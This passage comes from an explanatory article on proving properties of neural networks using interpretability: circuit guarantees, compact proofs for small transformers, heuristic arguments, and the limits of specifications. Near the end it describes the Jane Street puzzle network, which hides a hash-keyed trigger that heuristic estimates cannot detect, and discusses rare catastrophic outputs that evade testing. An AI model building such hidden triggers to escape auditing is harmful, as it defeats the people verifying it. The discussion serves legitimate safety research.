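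The guarantees are narrow. The digit network has about 10,500 parameters, and each circuit comes from just three pictures, in this case all of the same digit. A circuit for three pictures of a seven may not work for other sevens.

A circuit's output depends on what values replace the parts that the search has removed. These are commonly set to zero, but the parts may never be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, which requires the circuit to match the network on each reference picture for any values of the missing parts that the full network could produce on some input in the domain. The encoding for this guarantee runs the full network on a second input and passes the resulting values of the missing parts to the circuit.

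Circuits found with zeros or average values met this requirement in only 33 to 63 per cent of cases. The search by proof again succeeded every time, but on CIFAR-10 its circuits kept an average of about 66 of the 72 filters, so an analyst would still have to explain almost the whole network.

**Minimality.** The third guarantee concerns parts that a circuit does not need. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute

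v1 = b, v2 = v3 = a, v4 = v5 = a XOR b, v6 = 0,

where XOR is 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The network combines all six parts with XOR. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always b.

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} also returns b, but it no longer does if any one part is removed. A search that tries removing only one part at a time would stop here, although v2 and v3 could be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also show when their first two guarantees together ensure that this condition holds.

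Even then, the search may miss the smallest circuit. In the toy network, {v2, v4} returns b and none of its parts can be removed, but {v1} is smaller. To find out how small a circuit could be, Hadad and colleagues look for groups of parts whose removal breaks the network. If adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each group, which gives a lower limit on its size. On the digit network, some circuits from the simple search reached this limit, so no smaller circuit meets the same requirements.

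### Somani's attempts to connect programs and transformers

Somani tried several ways of connecting a readable program to part of a transformer. The most direct was to translate the circuit into formulas for a solver. He did this with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters, trained to choose closing quotation marks and brackets. Each task had 128 possible inputs, so running them all was enough to compare the circuit's choices with the program's, but he needed the solver for claims about continuous changes to the values inside the circuit.

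These claims were harder to settle. On a retrained version of the model, the verifier returned "unknown" for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task. It found no wrong choices, but small changes could cross a boundary in the custom normalisation layer, and the verifier could not analyse the calculation across that boundary. The proofs succeeded after Somani removed normalisation.

For circuits that are too hard to translate, his prototype *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* puts a small ReLU network, which imitates the circuit, between the circuit and the program. The argument therefore needs two links:

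circuit = imitation on all of D, and imitation = program on all of D.

If both hold, the program makes the same choices as the circuit on every input in D. If researchers check the first link only on some inputs, the result has been tested but not proved, even if they have proved the second link. The circuit also has to match the full model. Somani took his circuits from the sparse models of Gao and colleagues. They had measured how well each circuit did its task but had not proved that it always agrees with the model.

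The bracket and quotation programs both agreed with every example used to fit or select them. The solver then proved that the bracket program was equivalent throughout its bounded domain, but it found a counterexample for the quotation program. Given three tokens, an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the program chose a double quotation mark, while the circuit and its imitation chose a single one.

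The program's answer seems right, since the text contains an open double quotation mark. The program may therefore describe the intended task better than it describes the circuit. People run this risk whenever they write or select programs that look sensible, because a faithful program must also reproduce the network's mistakes.

Somani's proof for 1,280 prompts on his GPT-2-sized model concerns only two possible next tokens, the single and double quotation marks. The circuit has to score the correct mark above the other, but some unrelated word could score higher than both.

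His proof that small changes do not affect the choice is another use of a margin. Suppose the correct token leads by m, and let w be the difference between the vectors that turn the final residual stream into the two scores. If each coordinate of the stream can change by at most ε, the lead can shrink by at most

ε · (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|).

The choice is safe if the lead, m, is larger than the most it can shrink. With two coordinates, w = (0.5, −1.5) and m = 0.05, the lead can shrink by at most (0.5 + 1.5)ε = 2ε, so the choice is safe for any ε below 0.025. The smallest such limit among the 1,280 prompts was about 0.015, which is why the circuit passed with ε = 0.01.

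An earlier version of the encoding took about 494 seconds for a single prompt. At that rate, the full set would have taken about a week. With fixed attention and no normalisation, the calculation reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions, and all the checks together took 67 seconds.

These proofs apply to the circuit with the rest of the model switched off. The full modified model also made the right choice on all 1,280 prompts, but Somani established this by running it, not by proof. The guarantee about small changes does not automatically extend to the full model, because its other parts also add to the residual stream and may reduce the lead. The solver had also found a failure on a very short input, which Somani kept off the list. The proof remains valid but does not cover such inputs.

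### Matching the steps as well as the answers

A program and a network can give the same answers for different reasons. After retraining, Somani's small transformer could bypass the programs he had installed, even in a run where its predictions almost exactly matched the original model's. His GPT-2-sized model could also bypass its installed programs.

This does not affect a proof about outputs, but it matters to an engineer who wants to change the network or prove something about its internal values. Researchers have therefore proposed axioms for a valid interpretation, which essentially require each step of the explanation to correspond to a stage of the network. An analyst should be able to read a step's result from the activations at that stage, and replacing the network's own result with the explanation's should leave the network's behaviour roughly unchanged. The idea comes from abstract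 interpretation, a method for analysing ordinary programs by following simplified descriptions of their values.

The researchers tested the axioms on a transformer trained to solve 2-SAT problems. Such a problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, with two variables in each condition, such as

(A or B) and (not A or B).

The task is to decide whether any assignment satisfies all the conditions. Here one does, because B can be true. According to the researchers, the model parses the formula, then tries different assignments.

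This is a good example because a different algorithm would give the same answers. "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true. A program can follow chains of such implications and look for a variable that would have to be both true and false, without trying any assignments. Both methods are correct, so an analyst has to look at the intermediate steps to tell which one the transformer uses. The researchers present evidence that their interpretation satisfies the axioms, but this is weaker than a proof over a bounded domain.

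### When several programs fit the same network

Often, more than one explanation of the same behaviour in the same network passes the usual tests, as with the two algorithms for 2-SAT. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found this at every level it examined. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, different algorithms could match the same network's internal states, and the same algorithm could match different parts of its activations.

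Program extraction has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues note that different random starting weights or penalties on program length can produce different programs, although the programs are often similar in practice. For the task of copying strings in which no pair of adjacent letters repeats, they found two quite different programs. One builds a variable that records triples of letters, and the other uses only select and aggregate operations.

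A sceptic could conclude that such explanations are arbitrary. If {v1} and {v2, v4} both account for the toy network perfectly, which one we call "the" mechanism seems to depend more on the analyst's search than on the network.

This objection matters little for a proof about outputs, because the proof requires only one program that is close enough to the network throughout the domain. If two programs are both within d of the network on that domain, they are within 2d of each other. They may look very different, but they cannot support contradictory conclusions about the network's outputs there, so the analyst can choose the one that makes the proof easiest.

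The choice of program matters outside the domain. Between 0 and 1, the absolute-value network matches both "return x" and "return |x|", so either program can be used in a proof about that interval, but only "return |x|" is correct for negative x. An analyst who had checked only the interval would have no basis for preferring "return |x|".

The objection is also much stronger when someone wants to use the explanation to repair the network. A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being the only part of the network that produces it, as with the quote circuit in Somani's GPT-2-sized model. Someone trying to remove a dangerous behaviour would have to account for every part that can produce it.

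Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work in the same way without choosing an explanation of how either works. They make variants of each model by changing parts that do not seem to affect its behaviour. They then measure how well a linear transformation converts one model's internal activations into another's. If the two models use the same method, the second should resemble the first about as closely as the first model's own variants do.

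The score is 1 if these comparisons are at chance level, and 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants. Sun and Toneva tested it on 600 transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They built the models from six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. All the models were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their answers barely distinguished them. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting methods.

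They also examined GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

Such a test could save a lot of effort if it let researchers study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But it would not extend a proof about the small model to the larger one. A high score means that the models' activations are similar on a sample of sentences, which doesn't limit how much their outputs can differ.

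### Running the program instead of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro propose running the verified program instead of the network. This removes the need to check that the two match, but loses any of the network's abilities that the program does not reproduce.

A program that agrees with a network on 90 per cent of inputs can be much less accurate than the network. Suppose the network is right on 99 per cent of inputs and each input has one right answer. The program is then right on between 89 and 91 per cent, so it makes at least nine times as many mistakes as the network, even if a proof shows that it satisfies a safety property on every input.

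This loss does not arise if the network converts exactly to a program, as the modified transformers in Friedman, Wettig and Chen's *Learning Transformer Programs* do. The program is then as accurate as the trained transformer, but the design restrictions may have limited what the transformer could learn.

Replacing only part of a network is a compromise. *SymTorch* (2026) replaces a language model's MLP layers with formulas fitted to them, which makes the model faster but less accurate. Somani replaced attention heads, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose slightly on ordinary web text, from 24.7 to 25.6. He did not test the modified model on a broad set of other tasks, where a loss might be more noticeable.

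A mismatch can also be an improvement. In the quotation mark example, the program apparently gave the right answer where the circuit gave the wrong one. Someone who wants to understand the network has to reject that program, but it might be preferable if the goal is only to get quotation marks right.

Engineers could also use the program only within its proved domain and send every other input to the network. The proof would then cover every answer the program gives, and the system would keep the network's other abilities. This requires a reliable check that an input is in the domain. For an aircraft controller, the check can be as simple as comparing distances and speeds with fixed limits. For a language model, a domain such as "questions about medicine" has no comparable boundary, and if another neural network had to recognise it, the guarantee would depend on that network too.

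## Using an understanding of the network to shorten a proof

The proofs in the previous section linked a network to a readable program. Understanding how a network works can also shorten a proof about the network itself, if it shows which inputs a verifier can treat as a single case. In 2024, Gross and colleagues ran the most direct test of this idea so far. They wrote 102 proof strategies for one kind of small transformer, each using an understanding of its mechanism to a different degree, and measured the length of each proof and the accuracy it guaranteed.

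### Finding the largest of four numbers

The transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. A computer can run the transformer on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible lists, so Gross and colleagues could compare the accuracy each proof guarantees with the true accuracy. They trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, each on 384,000 random lists, and the copies were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible lists on average.

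The network's answer depends on two tables and a shortcut. For a given final number in the list, the attention table gives the score of each number the head could read. The copying table shows how reading a number changes the scores of the 64 possible answers. The shortcut carries the final number to the output without going through the attention head.

Gross and colleagues inspected these parts and found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the list 12, 29, 7, 30, the 30 therefore gets about 77 per cent of the attention and the 29 gets nearly all the rest. If the 29 were a 27, the 30 would get about 98 per cent. In the copying table, a number raises its own score by about 22 more, on average, than it raises any other number's score. Copying is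 unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 has a maximum that small.

The order of the list hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy changed by at most 0.01 percentage points. The shortcut also has little effect.

### How the proofs work

Each strategy contains a calculation, C, that takes the network's weights and returns a number. Gross and colleagues prove by hand that, for any weights in a network of this design,

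C(weights) ≤ accuracy of the network with those weights.

Running C on a particular network then gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and the record of the run completes the proof. The general argument is short by comparison, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

The inequality holds even if the explanation that inspired C is wrong, though a bad explanation can make the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful. Most uses of interpretability lack this protection, so a plausible but mistaken explanation can mislead people without anyone noticing.

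The guarantee covers all 16.8 million lists, whereas most of the competition's robustness proofs cover only inputs close to one picture. However, a proof of 95 per cent accuracy allows for mistakes, because it does not establish whether the network is right on up to 5 per cent of the lists. Gross and colleagues could not have proved that every answer is correct, because most of their networks make a few errors.

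Gross and colleagues use pessimal ablation, which replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with the values that do the most damage to the answer. Researchers who test a circuit often use zeros or average values instead. Suppose the attention head puts the correct number 8 points ahead of its closest rival, and the shortcut can change the difference by at most 5. The correct number then wins by at least 3, so there is no need to calculate the shortcut's effect on this particular list. If the head's lead were only 4, the proof would have to count the list as a failure, even if the shortcut made no difference.

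### From 17 million lists to a few thousand cases

The main results are averages over the 151 networks:

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
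| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention table | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. Brute force treats the network as a list of 64 scores for each of 2^24 inputs, or 2^30 numbers in total. The other strategies need only a few 64-by-64 tables.

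**Brute force** runs the network on every list. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of cases by 64.

**The cubic proof** requires work that grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It checks only lists with at most three different values: the maximum, the final number and one other. For the list 12, 45, 30, 7, it checks simpler lists such as 12, 45, 12, 7 and 30, 45, 30, 7. The head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of 12s and 30s cannot cause a larger error than the worse of the two would alone. If the network is right on all the simpler lists that can be made from these values, it must also be right on the original.

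There are only 87,360 ways to choose the three values, although the proof must also cover each possible number of copies of the third value. The proof saves further work by calculating the tables once and looking up their entries, instead of running the whole network for each case. This approach loses about 4.6 percentage points of accuracy, partly because the proof assumes the worst-case order of the list.

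Inspecting the network accounts for less of this saving than it might appear from the table. The argument about weighted averages holds for any one-layer transformer of this design, whatever it has learned, and a brute-force check could also look up entries in tables. Inspection does show that order hardly matters in these networks, which is why assuming the worst about it weakens the result so little.

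**The sub-cubic proof** depends much more on what the networks learned. When the maximum is much larger than the other numbers, the head gives them so little attention that their exact values are unimportant. The proof therefore uses a gap for each case, typically between 1 and 5, and groups together all numbers at least that far below the maximum. With a maximum of 45 and a gap of 3, it assumes that every number up to 42 is as harmful as the worst of them. This leaves 2,080 pairs of a maximum and a final number, each with a few possible counts of smaller numbers.

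Lists with a 43 or a 44 next to the 45 fall outside the group, and the proof counts them as failures. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the proof counted about 6.9 per cent of all lists as failures for this reason. Much of the remaining loss comes from assuming the worst case for different parts of the network separately, even though those worst cases may never occur together.

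The averaging trick recovers some of this loss. Suppose one part of the network contributes 10y to a score and another contributes −10y, where y is either 0 or 1, so the total is always 0. If the proof minimises the two parts separately, it gets 0 for the first and −10 for the second, which gives a lower bound of −10 on the total. Interval bounds make the same kind of error. The trick moves the average effect of y from one part to the other before minimising, so that the two contributions cancel. For these networks it raised the proved accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent, with almost no extra computation.

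The simplified attention table uses the finding that a number's attention score depends almost entirely on how large the number is. Gross and colleagues split the table into a remainder and a simple pattern, in which one value per token measures how much attention that token attracts. The pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next-largest component. The proof calculates the pattern exactly and bounds the remainder. This should save work as the number of tokens grows, but with only 64 tokens the operation count did not fall.

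Across the whole table, proofs that rely on more understanding guarantee less, but they are also shorter, and shorter proofs have to throw away more detail. The comparison therefore doesn't show that understanding makes proofs worse. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same type, the guaranteed accuracy was higher for networks whose attention tables were closer to the simple pattern, so a proof of a given length could guarantee more when the explanation fitted the network more closely.

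### Longer lists

The advantage over brute force grows quickly with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues trained more networks to find the largest of five, ten or twenty numbers and reused the same strategies:

| Numbers in the list | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Accuracy proved, cubic | Accuracy proved, sub-cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 94.1% | 70.5% |
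| 10 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 88.4% | 56.1% |

For twenty numbers, brute force would need about 2^70 times as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes. It guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent, well below the true accuracy, which Gross and colleagues estimated at 99.5 per cent by sampling, but brute force could not give any guarantee. This is the strongest result in the paper because it shows that a proof can cover a domain far too large to enumerate.

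The operation counts leave out the work of finding the explanation and designing the proof. For example, the sub-cubic proof takes its gaps from a table prepared in advance. The proof's length includes storing and checking this table, but not calculating it, and the simplest way to calculate it takes longer than brute force. Gross and colleagues expect that a better method would be easy to find. The same explanation also worked for all 151 networks, so the work of finding it is shared among them.

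They compare against brute force, although a solver such as α,β-CROWN can also avoid checking inputs one at a time. The results show that understanding a network can greatly shorten a proof, but not that a general-purpose solver would have done worse on the same networks. A proof based on the explanation may well have an advantage, because such a solver would have to bound products of queries and keys, which is difficult. Testing this would require trying both approaches on the same theorem.

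### Why small unexplained errors become large

Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle to shorter proofs is the build-up of small unexplained errors. The attention table is the product of four matrices: one for the final number, two belonging to the head, and one for the numbers the head could read. Each matrix contains a strong pattern, which the explanation accounts for, and a remainder that looks like random noise. Multiplying the four remainders gives a table of errors, and the proof has to bound how much the errors in one row can differ.

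In the network they examined most closely, the largest difference was about 1.85. For comparison, raising a number by 1 changes its attention score by about 6.9 on the same scale, so the errors are too small to make the head prefer a smaller number. However, finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which is the work a shorter proof is trying to avoid. Cheaper methods give much looser limits:

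| Method | Limit on the difference | Equivalent gap between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and read the table | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply everything out, then find the most the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Find the most each matrix can stretch a vector, then multiply the four results | 43 | 6 |
| Carry row-by-row limits through the matrices one at a time | 97 | 14 |
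| Measure the overall size of each matrix, then multiply the four results | 2,732 | about 400 |

With a limit of 97, the proof can't rule out that the head attends more to a 32 than to a 45. It can guarantee that the head attends most to the maximum only when the maximum exceeds the other numbers by at least 15, which happens in about 36 per cent of lists. That is close to the 31.6 per cent accuracy that proofs using this method established. With a limit of 2,732, the proof would be useless, since no two numbers in the list can differ by more than 63.

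The limits are so loose because each matrix stretches vectors more in some directions than in others. A method that takes little compute has to assume that consecutive matrices stretch the same direction most. This rarely happens in noise, but the proof has to rule it out.

A simpler case has 100 errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If they all have the same sign, the total is 10 or −10. If the signs are unrelated, the total is usually between −2 and 2, and the chance that all 100 are positive is 1 in 2^100. A proof that uses only the size of each error must still allow for a total of 10. Proving a smaller limit requires some information about the signs, but checking all 100 of them would make the proof long again.

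Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, better inspection won't solve the whole problem, because there may be nothing more to understand about the noise. This is especially concerning for language models, because their known features leave much larger errors unexplained and their many layers give those errors more chances to grow.

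### Extending the method to ReLU layers

The networks that find a maximum have no MLP layer, a serious omission because MLP layers hold a large share of a language model's weights. Two follow-up papers, both co-authored by Gross, applied the method to networks with ReLU units.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. This works like a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had worked out that the networks represent each number a as a point at the angle ka, for some frequency k. The network averages the points for a and b to get a point at the angle k(a + b)/2. The MLP layer then has to double this angle. Nobody had explained how it does so, and researchers had confirmed it only by running every input.

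Yip and colleagues found that each of the 512 ReLU units has its own angle φ. The unit responds to the input shifted by φ, and affects the output with a shift of 2φ. Adding up many such units approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle and c is a possible answer. The right side is largest when c equals a + b on the 59-hour clock. Each unit works like one rectangle in the usual picture of an area under a curve, with a width that depends on its weights.

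A proof can check this account by bounding the difference between the rectangles and the curve. Where this bound is needed, the curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so its height cannot change much within a narrow rectangle. The calculation goes through the units once and covers all values of a, b and c, without running the MLP layer on each input.

For the four frequencies in the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the bounds on the error were between 48 and 70 per cent of the average size of the integral. The actual errors were 3 to 5 per cent, less than a tenth of the bounds. Yip and colleagues count any bound below 100 per cent as informative, so the explanation succeeds by their standard. But the bounds cover only how well the units approximate the integral. A proof that the network adds correctly would also have to show that the right answer scores higher than every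 wrong one. With a single frequency, the right answer gets a cosine of 1 and the closest wrong answer gets 0.994, so an error of 48 per cent could easily reverse their order. The network combines several frequencies to separate the answers more clearly.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proved accuracy for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In the main task, the network is given two rearrangements of five objects, x and y, and has to identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 ordered pairs.

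Wu and colleagues found additional structure that accounts for parts of two different earlier explanations of such networks. In an idealised version of the network, the score for an answer z depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. For the correct answer, this combination always leaves every object in place. The correct answer's lead over the wrong answers is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs, and one run of the idealised network is enough to find it.

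The proof then applies the margin argument from the previous section. For each pair, it bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, then counts the pairs for which the correct answer's lead is larger than that bound.

This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained, 45 got a guarantee of at least 95 per cent accuracy, but about half got a guarantee near zero. They examined the failures and found that many of these networks lacked part of the expected structure. All of them fit the two earlier descriptions, so the difference became clear only when the proofs failed.

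They also tried to turn one of the earlier explanations into a proof, but the proof guaranteed nothing for any of the networks. Experiments that intervene on a network's parts had not exposed this weakness, and they gave similar results even on a network where the explanation could not be true. A strong guarantee is therefore good evidence for an explanation, but a weak one is harder to interpret because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the proof may rest on unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

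Together the three papers cover only a small part of a modern transformer:

| | Attention | ReLU layer | Layer normalisation | Layers | What the proof bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | learned | none | none | 1 | accuracy |
| Yip and colleagues | fixed at one half | yes | none | 1 | error of the MLP layer |
| Wu and colleagues | none | yes | none | 1 | accuracy |

None of these proofs deals with learned attention and a ReLU layer in the same network, or with errors that pass from one layer to another. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) still regard compact proofs as a promising way to judge explanations, because a proof measures both accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi also worked on the proofs about rearrangements. Their paper describes scaling the method to much larger models, where superposition causes extra noise, as an open problem.

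Ayonrinde and Jaburi also list a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues on fine-tuning networks to match interpretations of them. This would reduce the unexplained remainder by changing the network, much as Somani altered a transformer until he could verify it. The guarantee would then apply to the fine-tuned network.

### Replacing the proof with an estimate

Gross and colleagues suggest another way to deal with the build-up of errors, by no longer assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, has been developing this idea, which it calls heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument works through a network's calculation step by step, as a proof does, but produces a best estimate that later arguments can revise.

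**The presumption of independence** is the rule that fills the gaps. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set it out in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the estimate for their average product is

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y],

where E stands for the average. For the 100 errors of +0.1 or −0.1, this rule treats the signs as unrelated and gives a typical total of about 1, where a proof had to allow for 10.

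The rule can work well or fail on the network with two ReLU units from the earlier examples. The units receive x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each unit outputs 1/3 on average, so the rule estimates that the average product of the two outputs is 1/9, reasonably close to the true value of 1/12.

The two units never both output more than 1, because their inputs add up to 2x1, which is at most 2. But each unit outputs more than 1 for one input in eight, so the rule gives an estimate of 1 in 64 for both. A better heuristic argument would include the fact about the sum and lower the estimate to zero.

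The rule can also underestimate, which is the dangerous direction. If the second unit were a copy of the first, both would exceed 1 for one input in eight, eight times as often as the rule predicts. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a general procedure that would accept good corrections of this kind and reject misleading ones. They listed properties it should have, but knew of no procedure that had them all.

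**Surprise accounting** is ARC's proposal for deciding whether an explanation is good enough. It counts surprise in bits, where an event with a probability of 1 in 2^n costs n bits. The total has two parts:

surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once the explanation is accepted.

Suppose a network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. If each answer were a coin flip, accounting for them would take 20 bits. An analyst then notices that two weights are almost equal, a coincidence with probability 1 in 64, and that this equality makes all 20 answers correct. Accounting for the coincidence takes 6 bits and the answers need no more, so the total falls from 20 to 6. An explanation that just listed the 20 answers would take 20 bits itself, leaving the total unchanged. By this measure, a good explanation has to be both short and accurate, like a compact proof, but it can leave some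 noise unexplained without assuming the worst case for it.

**Estimating rare outputs** is the application most directly relevant to safety. If a model produces a catastrophic output for one input in a billion, a million random tests would probably miss it. Analyzing the model's internal calculation might let us estimate the probability of such an output more accurately.

Activation extrapolation measures how a model's internal values ordinarily vary and extrapolates to values too rare to observe. Suppose the bad output occurs when some score is more than six standard deviations above its average. If the score follows a normal distribution, that happens about once in a billion inputs, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate the average and standard deviation. This estimate could be badly wrong if the score has a different distribution far from its average, for example because an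 unusual phrase produces very high scores.

With importance sampling, the tester instead searches for inputs that make the output more likely, tests these more often, and corrects for having done so. For example, suppose a model fails whenever a random string starts with "qqqq", which only one string in 456,976 does. If the tester discovers that q's increase the risk, they can make half of the strings start with "qqqq" and give each failure a correspondingly small weight. The estimate is then accurate after a few hundred tests. But if the search misses the pattern, the tester is likely to conclude that the model is safer than it is.

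Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared these approaches in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) by trying to estimate how often a particular token would be a small transformer's top choice. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This is a mixed result for heuristic arguments, because importance sampling relies on finding examples of the failure and does not need an explanation of the network. Wu and Hilton also point out that engineers could train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a bad output, which would extend the usual practice of training on failures already found.

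An estimate lacks the main advantage of a proof, which is that the result holds for every input in the domain. Even a correct estimate of one failure in a billion implies about ten failures in ten billion uses. The estimate also applies only to the assumed input distribution, just like a score on random samples.

The Jane Street puzzle shows how badly an independence assumption can fail when a network is built to deceive. The network gives a positive output only if 16 bytes match a fixed value. If each byte matches independently with probability 1 in 256, the chance for any one text is 1 in 2^128, and the estimated chance that any of ten billion two-word texts works is about 3 in 10^29. Yet one does work, because the designers chose it in advance and built the network around its hash. The weights contain no visible sign of this, so someone using a heuristic argument would have no reason to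 revise the estimate. Requiring a proof that the output is never positive would have prevented this mistake, because no such proof exists.

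## Which properties can be stated precisely enough to prove

The claim that the Jane Street network never gives a positive output can be written in a few symbols. Most of what people want from an AI system is harder to put into a formula, and a proof is only as useful as the formula it proves. Suppose an engineer specifies a sorting program by requiring its output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 meets this requirement, so a verifier would correctly report a proof. The engineer also has to require that the output contain exactly the numbers in the input.

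### From output limits to harmful advice

| Property | Formal statement | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit | if x is in P, then f(x) ≤ c | the region P and the limit c |
| Robustness around an input x̂ | if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ | x̂, a measure of distance, ε and δ |
| Monotonicity | if x′ equals x except for a larger value of one input, then f(x′) ≥ f(x) | the choice of input |
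| Agreement with an algorithm g | f(x) = g(x) for every x in D | g and the domain D |
| "Never gives harmful advice" | no accepted formula | a definition of harm |

Limits on a network's outputs are easiest to write when its inputs have physical units. For example, the engineers who designed the aircraft collision-avoidance software could describe a dangerous approach in feet and radians.

Cordeiro and colleagues class robustness as a geometric property because it can be stated without knowledge of the task. It is also a weak requirement. If a network mistakes a picture of a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and makes the same mistake after every small change to the picture, it is robust around that picture.

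A classifier that tells cats from dogs cannot be robust around every possible input. Someone could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in steps no larger than ε, and if no step may change the label, both pictures must get the same label. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a compromise, confidence-based robustness, which lets the label change near the boundary between two classes.

Monotonicity is defined by comparing a network's outputs on two inputs. For example, a lender might require that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never lower an applicant's score. The network from the earlier examples, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), is monotone in x1 because raising x1 raises the input to both units. It is not monotone in x2, because when x1 is 0, y equals |x2|, which falls from 1 to 0 as x2 rises from −1 to 0. A solver can check this kind of property using two copies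 of the network, one for each input.

A known algorithm gives the most complete specification, since it determines the right answer for every input. The binary adder that MIPS extracted had such a specification, but Max Tegmark calls that adder a toy example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. People rarely train a network for a task they can already program, so few useful networks have a known algorithm to check them against.

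Harm is much harder to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that a rule against causing harm needs formal definitions of both harm and causation. Theoretical proposals exist for each, but neither is easy to formalise in general. For example, a network might recommend a dose of medicine that would help an adult but poison a child, and its input may not show which of them will take it. Whether the output causes harm therefore depends on what happens afterwards, which a condition on inputs and outputs doesn't cover.

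An engineer can put something more precise in its place. For example, a second network h could score each answer for harm, and the specification could be

h(f(x)) ≤ t for every x in D.

This is an ordinary output limit on the two networks combined. But if h gives a dangerous answer a low score, the proof does not rule out that answer.

### The embedding gap

Even a precise property can cover the wrong inputs. People want a network to behave well on the inputs it will receive in use, which make up a tiny part of all possible lists of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues note that these inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition. Most specifications approximate them with small regions around the training examples.

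Such a region can contain impossible inputs. Suppose a form has yes-or-no questions, and the network receives each answer as 0 or 1. A solver could treat each combination of answers as a separate case, but 20 questions would give about a million combinations. The usual shortcut is to allow every value from 0 to 1, including values like 0.97 that match neither answer. If the network fails only at such values, the solver will report a counterexample that cannot occur.

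The region can also miss inputs that matter. For a picture of a black wall against a white sky, a region that lets each pixel change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range contains an enormous number of faint speckle patterns. It does not contain the same scene photographed from slightly further left, because moving the wall's edge by one pixel turns some pixels from black to white. The boxes around sentence embeddings in the safeNLP benchmark have the same two faults.

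A solver can prove properties of lists of numbers, but the properties people care about involve roads, aircraft or sentences. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two. Their programming language, also called Vehicle, lets engineers state a property in the problem's own terms.

### A specification in metres

Daggitt and colleagues use the example of a simulated car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind that pushes it sideways. At each time step, a controller receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. They want to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres.

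They divide the proof into three parts:

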